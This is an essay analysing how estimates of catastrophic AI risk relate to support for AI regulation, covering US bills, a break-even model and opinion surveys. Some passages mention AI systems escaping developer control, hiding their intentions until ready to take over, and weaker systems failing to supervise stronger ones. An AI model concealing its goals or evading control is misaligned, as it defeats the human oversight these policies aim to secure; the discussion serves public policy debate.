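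They oppose detailed rules for now because governments are bad at predicting technology. For example, in 1992 Congress passed a law on home audio recording that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. But they would let governments spend almost unlimited money on preparation. They think a 5% chance of improving such an important transition would easily justify a measure, even if it would otherwise achieve nothing.

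This proposal is attractive because people can support it without agreeing on p(doom). Someone who puts the risk at 2% can support it as a modest precaution. It suits someone with a very high estimate less well, because developers continue their work while the government prepares. It also depends on officials recognizing the danger in time and being willing to use their new powers, which a later government would inherit and might abuse.

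### Audits and emergency powers

The FRONTIER Act would give the government some of these powers immediately. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026 with four other cosponsors. Its requirements depend on the developer's size and include independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

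Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI, explains that the government would license competing organizations to do these checks. Developers and the licensed organizations would have to meet the same public standard, the "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". The government could revoke an organization's license if its work proved unreliable. This partly answers the worry that companies will write weak safety plans and then pass audits by following them.

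Anthropic has shown members of Congress a draft bill of its own. The table compares it with the FRONTIER Act as introduced.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The commerce secretary | A federal judge in Washington, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Condition | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | A foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage |
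| Source of the danger | Not limited to one type of accident or misuse | A biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control |
| Outside checks | Licensed organizations | Registered evaluators, who must report an imminent risk within 72 hours |

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes Anthropic's draft bill. Charlie Bullock, who wrote the essay on radical optionality with Christoph Winter, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

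The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are common in American bills. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds similar ones in every US bill it examined, while the EU's definition also covers harms such as rights violations. The American thresholds look high next to ordinary safety rules, since a regulator would not usually wait for a medicine to endanger 50 people, but they are far below the scale of human extinction.

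For someone worried about extinction, the word "imminent" is a more serious limit. Suppose each year of AI development carries a 1% risk of extinction. The risk over ten years is almost 10%, but an official might never be able to show that a particular model was about to cause a disaster. If a system hid its intentions until it was ready to take over, there would be no time for a court hearing once the danger became imminent. Fathom wants the government to have milder powers it can use earlier, such as making a company fix a known weakness.

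None of these proposals had become law by the start of December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and said it could be part of a package eligible for a House vote in December. But Lau and colleagues cite a report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may proceed without him. Her new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. It would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the new Congress begins in January, so she would have to introduce it again.

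Anthropic's proposal was still an early, private draft in November, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). In the Senate, John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have been working on another bill. Rozen's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported in September that negotiators were considering whether to make companies show that they were taking reasonable precautions. The ARI letter went further, demanding that the government, not the companies, set the safety standards.

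### Approval and bans

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would go further and require companies to get federal approval before deploying an advanced model. Their 2025 bill would fine a company $1 million for each day it deployed a model without complying, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". Supporters want such a veto because a company would have to satisfy the government before deployment, rather than the government having to prove an emergency afterwards.

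Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think even this is far too weak. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers train AI systems without understanding the result, so they can't reliably give a system the goals they intend. They expect a superintelligence built with anything like current methods to pursue other goals and kill everyone. On this view, audits have little value, because no system of this kind would be safe enough to approve and humanity would not get a second attempt.

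They therefore want a worldwide halt. Countries would gather advanced chips in places that international inspectors could monitor, and the limit on unmonitored chips might be as low as eight of the best chips from 2024. Publishing research that makes AI training more efficient would be illegal. If a country refused to stop and diplomacy failed, they would accept a military strike on its data centers.

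If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, almost any workable ban is better than continued development. But their estimate is far above the 10% median among AI researchers, and the ban would create its own risks, including war between nuclear powers.

The Sanders and Casar bill is the closest proposal in Congress. WLRN reports that its definition of superintelligence includes systems that could overthrow the US government. But an American law would not meet the demands of Yudkowsky and Soares, who think a superintelligence built anywhere would kill Americans too. Winter and Bullock think an international ban has no realistic chance of becoming law soon.

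### Developers who ask for rules

Some companies that these laws would restrict have asked for regulation. In June 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that it was time for "more serious and binding regulation of AI" and compared AI to cars, aircraft and medicines, according to Quartz (2026). On September 9, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026).

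Three days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to CNA, he feared that AI agents acting together might seize the internet in six months to a year. The essay proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries, according to the news agency ANI. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that development should slow down. One would expect this if developers were caught in a race, because each might be willing to slow down if the others did too. However, agreement on social media doesn't bind anyone, and coordinating a slowdown is different from passing a law.

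ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that President Trump led the opposition to these calls. He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them. His question could instead support the calls, since people who ask for rules that would hurt them are probably sincere.

A better reply is that the rules might help large companies, which can use regulation to keep out smaller rivals, as the theory of regulatory capture predicts. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* points out that Anthropic would be subject to the bill it wrote.

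The evidence on Anthropic's motives is mixed. Anthropic based the bill on its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which would cover only companies that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Start-ups would be exempt, so the duties would do little to keep them out of the market. But the draft would also override some state laws and bar every federal agency except the Commerce Department from suspending a model. In June, the government had used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, so the company has an interest in limiting this power. Congress can accept the case for audits without adopting the limits on state laws and federal agencies.

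### Whether legislation would provide the restraint

These arguments show that developers need more restraint than the market gives them, but not that Congress would provide it. In its letter, ARI infers from the companies' record that the government should set the standards, but a company's failures are not evidence that officials would do better.

Tabarrok argues that governments also have bad incentives. A bad law is less permanent than extinction, but Winter and Bullock note that regulations are hard to change.

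Congress may also fail to act, or Trump may veto what it passes. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who supports more action, told the Associated Press that "we never do anything until we have a holy heck moment". If Congress acts only after a shock, it may pass a law in a hurry, and any law would come too late if the first shock is human extinction.

Supporters of regulation sometimes reply that the danger is so great that governments have to try. Richard Ngo rejects this in the comments on Tabarrok's post. He quotes the researcher Scott Garrabrant, who advises people who think everything is doomed to "try not to mess anything up". If these people are right, humanity will probably lose anyway, so they should focus on the possibility that they are wrong. In that case, a drastic intervention could ruin a good future.

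Garrabrant's advice makes sense for someone who thinks nothing can help. It is less persuasive for someone who puts the risk at 80% but thinks a law could halve it, because her action would then matter a great deal. She still has to explain why she expects the law to work, which is easier for a reporting law, which would probably do little damage if it failed, than for a worldwide ban, which could leave the least cooperative governments in control of AI.

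## When a high risk estimate and zero regulation are consistent

Two people can both put p(doom), the probability that AI kills everyone, at 20% and still disagree about a law, because they may disagree about how much it would change that probability. In the comments on Tabarrok's post, a reader called Orpheus16 advised people worried about AI to ally with those who want the same policies, rather than with everyone who thinks the danger is large. Someone with a low p(doom) may think regulation would reduce it further with little downside, while others may expect regulation to raise a p(doom) they already consider high.

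### A break-even test

A small model helps to show which beliefs matter. It is only an illustration and doesn't come from any published study. It has four quantities:

- p is the risk that advanced AI kills everyone if there is no rule.
- r is the fraction of that risk that the rule removes.
- d is the number of years by which the rule delays AI.
- b is the chance that the rule itself causes a comparable catastrophe, for example by helping a government to become a permanent tyranny.

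The model counts only people alive today and assumes that successful AI would end all ordinary deaths. About 0.7% of the world's population dies each year, the figure Barnett used, so a year of delay does as much harm as a 0.7% chance of extinction. The rule is worth having if

p × r > 0.007 × d + b

The left side is the risk that the rule removes, and the right side is the harm it does. Suppose that p is 10% and a rule delays AI by one year but has no dangers of its own. To do more good than harm, it has to remove more than 7% of the risk, because the harm from the delay is 0.007 and 0.007 / 0.10 = 0.07.

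The table shows the share of the risk that a rule must remove to break even.

| p | Delay of 0.1 years, b = 0 | Delay of 1 year, b = 0 | Delay of 1 year, b = 2% | Delay of 10 years, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.5% | 35% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 10% | 0.7% | 7% | 27% | 70% |
| 20% | 0.35% | 3.5% | 13.5% | 35% |

"Impossible" means that the rule would do more harm than good even if it removed all the risk from AI.

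A post on LessWrong, *guys i might be an e acc*, does a similar calculation. The title refers to effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance faster. The writer puts the risk at 10% and guesses that a ten-year pause would halve it. About 60 million people die each year, so the pause would lead to 600 million ordinary deaths and prevent 400 million expected deaths from AI, a net loss of 200 million lives. The table gives the same result, because at 10% risk a ten-year delay has to remove 70% of the risk to be worthwhile, and this one removes only half. The writer accepts that a much higher estimate could reverse the result. If the risk were 80%, halving it would prevent 3.2 billion expected deaths.

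### What the model leaves out

Some of the model's simplifications make rules look worse than they are. For example, it counts all deaths equally, but many people think the death of a 90-year-old is less bad than the death of a child, and most people who die are old. If weighting deaths by age reduced the harm of a year's delay from 0.7 points to 0.1, a rule that delayed AI by a year would have to remove only 1% of a 10% risk to break even.

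The model also leaves out the extra years that people live before a catastrophe. A reader of the LessWrong post imagined a pause that only delayed certain extinction by ten years. Counting deaths makes the pause look like a loss of 600 million lives, even though it would give humanity about 80 billion more years of life.

The formula is also an approximation, because it counts everyone who dies during the delay as someone AI would have saved, when AI might have killed them instead. The error is small at low risk estimates. At an estimate of 80%, however, a one-year delay must remove 0.9% of the risk according to the formula, but only about 0.2% according to an exact calculation.

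Other dangers are also a reason not to delay. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that superintelligence could protect humanity from threats such as engineered viruses, so postponing it leaves people exposed for longer. If these threats came to 0.1% a year, the harm of a year's delay would rise from 0.7 to 0.8 points. That is a small change for someone who counts only present lives. But for someone who also counts future generations, the extra 0.1 points is almost the entire harm of waiting, because the ordinary deaths that make up the 0.7 points are a tiny loss next to extinction. McAleese concludes that delay tends to reduce total existential risk if AI risk is high compared with the other risks, and to increase it if AI risk is comparatively low.

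The model leaves out future generations because counting them would make almost any sacrifice look worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that a democratic government can't base its policy on such reasoning, since it would justify placing extreme burdens on people alive today. They also argue that the case for preventing catastrophes doesn't depend on that reasoning.

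### Whether a higher estimate favors regulation

If r and b stay the same, doubling p halves the share of the risk that a rule must remove to be justified. A higher estimate therefore makes a rule easier to justify, unless r also falls or b also rises.

The reasons for a high risk estimate can also be reasons to expect little from regulation. For example, the reasons Yudkowsky and Soares give for a very high estimate also imply that audits achieve little. A person who is more worried about the risk can therefore expect less benefit from an audit. An audit that removes 20% of a 10% risk reduces it by 2 percentage points, while one that removes 2% of an 80% risk reduces it by only 1.6.

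A rule may become more dangerous as a technology becomes more powerful, because whoever controls the technology gains more power, as Howard argues about licensing. Suppose someone raises her estimate of catastrophic risk from 10% to 40% and still expects licensing to remove a fifth of it. The expected reduction in risk rises from 2 percentage points to 8, so she should favor licensing more than before, unless she also thinks the chance of licensing causing a catastrophe has risen by more than 6 points.

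Charles Jones finds something similar for spending. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, assumes that companies will develop AI anyway and asks how much of its income a country should devote to making it safer. In his main example, there is a 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time, and money could remove up to half of it. It is best to spend nothing if

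ξ × T × W < 1

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that a full year's national income would eliminate, T is the number of years available, and W is the value of the lives at stake, measured in years of income. In the main example, ξ is 0.5, T is 10 and W is 0.6, so their product is 3 and the country should spend 15.8% of its income each year. If spending were one-fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero.

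Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. When the risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the best amount to spend on reducing it was zero in 33% of the simulations. When the risk ranged up to 10%, the share fell to 13%. A higher risk makes doing nothing less likely to be right, but it can still be right if no action would reduce the risk.

These results are about money, and a government can pay for safety research without regulating anyone. Someone with a high p(doom) could consistently want enormous public spending and no AI law, provided she thinks money would reduce the risk and rules wouldn't. The money would have to come from general taxes, though, because a special tax on AI chips, which Jones mentions as a possibility, would itself be a law made for AI.

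### Zero is a claim about every rule

Someone who opposes a particular bill only has to show that it fails the test. Zero regulation is a much stronger claim because it implies that every possible AI law fails, so one cheap, useful rule is enough to refute it. The mildest rules are therefore the hardest for a defender of zero regulation to argue against, and arguments against bans or licensing don't help with those.

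Suppose a rule requiring AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents would delay AI by a tenth of a year, or about five weeks, and create no dangers of its own. Someone who puts the risk at 20% should support the rule if it would remove more than 0.35% of that risk on average. She doesn't have to be confident that it will work. If she sees a 5% chance that it removes a tenth of the risk, and otherwise expects it to do nothing, the average reduction is 0.5% of the risk, which is above the threshold.

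But even a small risk from the rule itself could outweigh such a small benefit. Removing 0.5% of a 20% risk lowers it by 0.1 percentage points, and the delay does harm equivalent to 0.07 points. A 1 in 3,000 chance that the rule causes a catastrophe would cancel the remaining benefit of 0.03 points. A defender of zero regulation can therefore reject even this rule if she can explain how it might cause one.

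Someone who thinks the risk is high but opposes all regulation could also argue only that Congress won't pass any AI law worth having. That claim is easier to defend, because legislators often make good proposals worse. Opposing every AI bill might be a sensible policy if most are harmful and nobody can tell in advance which ones. But the claim is about Congress, so she should still support a good bill if she sees one. To oppose good bills too, she needs an objection that applies to all of them.

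### Fatalism

Someone with a high risk estimate could consistently favor zero regulation if they believed that no law can change what happens. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in the same order whatever it decides. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy.

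Barnett and colleagues' evidence is that inventions tend to appear as soon as earlier discoveries make them possible. In 1886, Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminum. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. They also argue that governments can hold back a technology only if it has good substitutes. The United States could do without more nuclear power because it had coal and gas, but nothing could replace nuclear weapons, and many countries built them. Barnett and colleagues expect no one to give up AI for long because it promises such large and rapid advantages.

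Human cloning is an obvious counterexample, because the world has avoided it. The reply is that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation.

This history is good evidence that someone will eventually build advanced AI, but not that AI will be equally dangerous however they build it. Two countries could develop the same system in the same year, one testing it carefully and the other not testing it at all. Barnett and colleagues accept that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible", which is all that most AI laws attempt.

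Critics also reject the broader claim. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, argues that people can influence which technologies come first. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* objects that the argument treats humanity's poor coordination as permanent, although coordination has been improving. Kulveit may be right about the trend, but coordination would also have to improve fast enough to matter before advanced AI arrives.

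Fatalism is a strange reason to oppose a law. If laws make no difference, r is zero, but so are d and b, so a fatalist would have no reason to fear a law that only adds some paperwork. Barnett and colleagues argue against delay because they want AI's medical benefits sooner, so they must think governments can affect the timing.

A more pessimistic fatalist might put the risk at 95%. She thinks that no company knows how to align a superintelligence, so a law can't usefully require it, and that countries will never agree to stop. Her view is consistent with zero regulation, but she must be very confident that regulation wouldn't help, because by the formula, a reporting duty that delayed AI by five weeks would be worthwhile if it removed just 0.07% of the risk.

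### Rules that grow

According to the ratchet argument, AI laws get stricter over time and rarely loosen. If so, even a harmless reporting requirement could be a mistake, because stricter laws would follow.

Tabarrok supports this with the National Environmental Policy Act, one of the great successes of the American environmental movement. He says the act has become a massive barrier to reducing carbon emissions, because it has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar and wind farms. The example is useful because it shows how a duty to produce information can become a barrier. The act mainly requires federal agencies to study and publish the environmental effects of what they do, but it causes delay because a project can't go ahead until the study is complete, and opponents can sue if they think the study is inadequate. An AI law would not cause delay in this way if it let a company release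 its model whatever outsiders thought of its report.

Bostrom explains how a temporary pause could become permanent. He compares officials who think "not today" each time a launch date for superintelligence arrives to a swimmer who has decided to swim but balks at the cold water. Even perfectly consistent officials could keep delaying. They will usually be neither very old nor very sick, so they may prefer to wait for decades, and by then their replacements will have the same reasons to wait. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay unless a single developer or an international body controlled the timing. He also thinks a pause is less likely to last too long if officials adopt it for practical reasons than if it results from a mass movement against AI.

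There is some evidence against a ratchet. Colorado repealed and replaced its law on algorithmic discrimination, and Trump removed federal constraints on AI when he returned to office. But two examples from a new field don't show how AI laws will develop over decades.

The break-even test can show how strong the ratchet would have to be. Suppose someone puts the risk at 10% and thinks a reporting duty would remove 1% of it without any delay, a benefit of 0.1 points. She fears it will lead to a licensing system that removes 20% of the risk but delays AI by five years. Licensing would then do 2 points of good and 3.5 points of harm, a net harm of 1.5 points. She should oppose the reporting duty if it makes licensing more likely by more than about 7 percentage points. That isn't much, so the ratchet is a serious argument for someone with her views.

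At an estimate of 20%, the same licensing system has a benefit of 4 points and is worth having. She then has no reason to worry that the reporting duty will lead to it, unless she thinks licensing carries its own risk of catastrophe. The ratchet argument therefore weakens as p(doom) rises, if nothing else changes.

The risk of a bad law counts against the reporting duty only to the extent that the duty increases it. If Congress would probably pass a licensing law after the next serious incident anyway, the duty may make no difference, or may help Congress write a better law. Congress could also have the duty expire unless legislators vote to keep it.

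### Waiting for better knowledge

McGinnis wants governments to write rules only when the threat is closer and people understand it better. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses a more ambitious version of this argument, in which a skeptic says that most of the problems advanced AI will create can wait until superintelligence exists. If it is aligned, it can help solve them, and if it isn't, solving them in advance won't have helped. This argument doesn't apply to alignment, which people need to solve first, so it is no reason to postpone laws meant to prevent an AI takeover.

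Waiting can still be better than acting now. Suppose the total risk is 20%, spread evenly over ten years. A crude law passed today would remove 10% of it, or 2 percentage points. A better law passed in three years would remove 20% of the remaining 14 points, or 2.8 points. If Congress can legislate only once, it should wait. If it can pass the crude law now and replace it in three years, it removes 3.4 points, more than either law would alone. The case for waiting depends on early laws being hard to replace.

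If AI might do irreversible harm, it can also be best to wait before using it. Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who show this for transformative technologies.

The wish to wait for better knowledge is a reason to oppose detailed technical standards. But much of the relevant evidence, such as failed safety tests and near misses, is held by the companies, and a reporting duty would make it public. The same wish is therefore a reason to support a reporting duty, unless the companies would publish the information without a law.

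### Outcomes worse than extinction

A defender of zero regulation may also believe that some outcomes would be worse than extinction. In the discussion of Tabarrok's post, a reader called Rudi C said that human extinction would be preferable to a stagnant totalitarian state.

Giving b more weight in the model accounts for this view. Suppose p is 20%, b is 2% and there is no delay. If permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction, a rule has to remove more than 10% of the risk to be worthwhile. If tyranny is three times as bad, the threshold rises to 30%. If it is ten times as bad, no rule with that value of b can be worthwhile, because it would have to remove more than 100% of the risk.

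Fear of tyranny is a consistent reason to oppose a worldwide ban, even for someone who thinks AI is very dangerous. It is a weak reason to oppose a reporting duty, which gives the government no power to stop anyone. The objection also depends on tyranny being more likely with regulation than without it. Kokotajlo, agreeing with a comment by Wei Dai, wrote that he supports some kinds of regulation partly because he thinks they will make totalitarianism less likely. If he is right, fear of tyranny is a reason to support those kinds of regulation.

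*guys i might be an e acc* gives a different reason to see extinction as less terrible. It imagines humanity dying out in 200 years because people become infertile, without anyone suffering. The writer would devote very little effort to preventing this, and cares mainly about people who exist or will exist. But if AI killed everyone, 8 billion people would die, and the break-even test counts only those deaths. Someone with these values therefore has no reason to hold a rule to a higher standard than the one in the table.

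### Whether the reasons fit together

Opponents of regulation usually offer several reasons at once. The economist Albert Hirschman divided the standard objections to reform into three groups in his 1991 book *The Rhetoric of Reaction*. *Reactionary rhetoric* quotes his definitions: perversity (the reform will make the problem worse), futility (it will have no effect) and jeopardy (it will endanger something valuable that society has already achieved). In the model, perversity is a high b and futility is a low r. Jeopardy is close to the harm from delay, except that most of AI's benefits have not been achieved yet.

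According to The New York Review of Books, Hirschman showed that these objections are mechanical and often wrong. That is a reason to check them carefully, but a familiar objection can still be correct. His categories are more useful for finding reasons that conflict with each other than for ruling out any single objection.

The futility and perversity arguments conflict most directly, since a law with no effect can't make anything worse. A defender can reconcile them by arguing that a law might fail to restrain reckless developers, who move abroad, while slowing careful ones, who stay and comply.

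Some opponents of regulation think the state is too incompetent to regulate AI but competent enough to become a tyranny. These beliefs can be consistent, because regulation and tyranny require different abilities. Officials who can't tell whether a model is safe can still close a laboratory, seize its chips and spy on the public. Tabarrok's account of nuclear technology fits this pattern, since governments held back civilian nuclear power while building huge arsenals. But if the danger comes from the state's power to coerce people, that danger is no reason to oppose a law that doesn't add to that power.

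Claiming that nobody can estimate the risk from AI is also hard to reconcile with confidently predicting that regulation would lead to disaster. A defender could reply that there is better evidence about tyranny, because history contains many tyrannies and no AI takeovers. But that evidence comes from ordinary tyrannies. Only a permanent, worldwide tyranny would be comparable to extinction, and there has never been one.

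The argument that delay will be deadly depends on AI transforming medicine soon, while waiting to regulate until we know more makes sense only if there is enough time to learn. Both positions can be right if the medical benefits arrive well before any system that could take over, but in that case the near-term danger is low.

The most coherent defense of zero regulation uses a different reason for each kind of rule. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% could oppose a ban because it might lead to tyranny, licensing because it would concentrate power, and reporting requirements because they would lead to licensing. These reasons don't contradict each other. The case against reporting requirements is the weakest, because it depends almost entirely on the claim that they would lead to licensing.

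Whether she is right then depends on several questions of fact:

- How much of the danger would each kind of rule remove, and would developers take the same precautions without it?
- How long would the rule delay AI, and would the work move to other countries?
- How likely is the rule to cause a catastrophe of its own?
- Does passing a light rule make a harmful one more likely than it would have been anyway?
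- Will AI cause smaller disasters first, early enough for governments to learn from them?

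## How risk estimates and policy views go together in practice

People who worry more about AI usually want more regulation of it, but there are many exceptions. Few studies measure views on both AI risk and regulation in the same people. Those that do usually measure concern about AI's risks in general instead of estimates of the probability of extinction, and their policy questions rarely distinguish support for zero regulation from opposition to one kind of rule.

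Most polls report only how many people want regulation. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77% of registered voters told Fox News in May 2026 that government action on AI regulation was extremely or very urgent. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that three-quarters of 2,000 American adults wanted strong regulation, though the institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Neither figure shows whether the people who wanted regulation feared a catastrophe.

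### Surveys of the public

The most direct evidence is in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which uses a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. The paper measures perceived risk by averaging respondents' ratings of four statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One statement was that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and the other three were that AI may harm the respondent, people in the United States, and future generations. Respondents also rated statements in favor of slowing AI down and of banning its most advanced forms.

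Perceived risk had a correlation of 0.60 with support for a slowdown and 0.64 with support for bans, which is strong for an opinion survey. The correlations remained substantial after the researchers controlled for age, income, politics, trust in government and several other factors.

Exceptions are still possible. If the answers roughly followed a bell curve, about 8% of people with a risk score of 6.2 out of 7 would lean against a slowdown. Some of those people might still want companies to publish safety plans. The risk score is also a poor measure of fear of extinction. Respondents agreed least with the statement about extinction, and someone who expected AI to harm future generations in other ways could get a high score.

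Elsey and Moss (2023) asked about extinction separately in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*. They polled 2,444 American adults in April 2023 for Rethink Priorities, a think tank, and estimate that 22% of adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years. People who thought extinction more likely were more likely to support a pause on some AI research. But they found no robust link between fear of extinction and support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines.

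The statistical method may have hidden part of that link. Elsey and Moss compared people who were equally worried about AI in daily life and expected the same benefits and harms from it. If fear of extinction makes people worry, and worry makes them want regulation, this comparison removes some of the effect it is meant to measure.

The poll also shows that many people want regulation without expecting a catastrophe. An estimated 70% of adults favored the agency. Even if that included everyone who thought extinction at least moderately likely, the remaining supporters would make up 48% of adults.

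The largest recent study is Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025, and asked how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation. On a 7-point scale, people who saw AI as a high risk scored 0.63 points above those who saw it as a low risk, after the researchers adjusted for other differences. The gap between people with high and low incomes was about the same size.

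People who were neutral about the risk showed the lowest support, scoring 0.21 points below those who thought the risk was low. People with little interest in AI may choose the middle answer to both questions. Neither left-right ideology nor trust in government made a significant difference.

In the 2023 American survey, people who trusted the government more were more likely to support a slowdown or a ban, but trust had a much smaller effect than perceived risk. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) finds that support for legal regulation depends largely on whether people think the policies are adequate. This fits the distinction between forecasting a danger and judging that a law would reduce it.

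None of these surveys shows that fear of AI causes support for regulation. A general dislike of AI could produce both, and someone who already wants regulation may exaggerate the danger to justify it. Some answers are also careless. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports obvious contradictions in some responses, and support for a government-mandated pause among some people who were unaware of the existential risk.

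### Surveys of AI researchers

There is less evidence about researchers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts when humanity should build AGI, with answer options ranging from "never" to "as fast as possible". Experts who took the risk more seriously generally wanted AGI later.

Respondents' preferences about when AGI should be built also matched their technical beliefs. Field asked how strongly they agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 out of 5, while those who wanted it never to be built averaged 1.8.

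Only about 10% of the people Field invited took part, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship program. Field also asked about the pace of development, not the law, and a researcher who wants AGI to arrive slowly may prefer that companies slow down voluntarily.

Field's results also show why a general expression of concern is a poor substitute for a risk estimate. About 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate them, so at least 20% must have agreed with both.

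Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, compared 120 AI experts with 400 registered American voters. The voters thought existential risks were more likely and wanted slower development. This result would be expected if fear leads to support for restrictions, but the two groups also differ in other ways, such as AI researchers having careers that depend on the field's progress. The comparison also doesn't show that the more worried people within each group want slower development.

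### The debate between Tegmark and Ball

Max Tegmark and Dean Ball have both stated their risk estimates alongside their policy views. Tegmark is a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Ball helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In late 2025, Shapira hosted a debate between them, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, on whether to ban superintelligence.

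Shapira asked Tegmark and Ball for their p(doom) if governments added no further regulation. Tegmark said the chance that humanity would lose control was more than 90%. Ball put the chance that AI would take over and kill large numbers of people at about 0.01%. The events differ slightly, because people could lose control and survive, but that difference can't explain such a large gap.

Tegmark based his figure partly on a paper he wrote with students. They studied a popular plan for controlling superintelligence, in which weaker systems supervise stronger ones in stages, and calculated that it would fail 92% of the time even in their most optimistic scenario. This is evidence against that plan, but other methods might work better.

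Tegmark wanted an "FDA for AI". A company would measure a powerful system's harms and benefits, and independent experts would decide whether the company could release it. He compared this to nuclear power, where a company must show that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it can build a reactor. He said he would be happy to start with one light requirement, a good quantitative case that the system would not overthrow the US government. He thought trial and error worked well for less dangerous tools, such as AI that predicts the shapes of proteins.

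Ball doubted that such a regulator would keep to catastrophic risks. AI threatens many jobs and businesses, and he expected that the people who stood to lose would use the regulator to block it. He said he wouldn't be particularly concerned if the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, because he expected the justices to vote 9–0 that it wasn't. He was more worried about a panel of interest groups with vague fears about the economy.

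He also argued that good safety standards come from experience, so regulators who write them too early will get them wrong. His worst fear was a kind of tyranny in which a small group controls AI and most people have little power. He thought licensing would make this more likely.

Tegmark replied that people can't learn from a mistake that ends human control. Ball said that companies wouldn't release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. Tegmark answered that companies might not know a model could do that, just as the makers of thalidomide didn't know the drug would cause birth defects.

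Ball accepted that liability law can't deal with extinction, or with a pandemic that does $100 trillion of damage, more than any company could pay. He had worked on rules for screening orders of synthetic genetic material, to stop people from making pathogens, and said he had supported some AI laws. He was also open to having companies give guarantees about how they test their models. His position is closer to light-touch regulation than to zero regulation.

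Ball's and Tegmark's risk estimates alone could explain why they disagreed about an FDA for AI. By the break-even test in the previous section, someone with Ball's estimate should accept a delay of only about five days for a rule that removed all the risk, while someone with Tegmark's estimate should accept a delay of more than ten years for a rule that removed a tenth of it. Ball's doubts about regulators matter more for someone who puts the risk at 10%, because that person would have to weigh the harm Ball predicts against a real benefit.

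Tegmark's 90% also assumes that governments do nothing. He fears AI but has confidence in regulation, and he said he was quite optimistic overall, partly because he didn't expect China to allow a race to build something it couldn't control.

### Named people in four groups

The table sorts people by their risk estimate and policy view, counting 10% or more as high. The 2025 figures for Eliezer Yudkowsky, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk come from the list in *The AI Risk Spectrum*.

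| Group | Person | Estimate | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High estimate, more regulation | Yudkowsky | Above 95% (2025) | Worldwide halt (2025) |
| | Tegmark | Above 90% without regulation (2025) | Approval before release (2025) |
| | Amodei | 10–25% (2025) | Binding regulation (2026) |
| | Musk | 10–30% (2025) | More government oversight (2026) |
| High estimate, little regulation | Matthew Barnett | Not much more than 10% (2024) | Against burdensome rules that appreciably delay AI (2024) |
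| Low estimate, no new regulation | Donald Trump | Called AI takeover a hoax (2026) | Only guardrail needed is a strong, smart president (2026) |
| Low estimate, some regulation | Ball | About 0.01% (2025) | Against a ban and licensing, for some AI laws (2025) |

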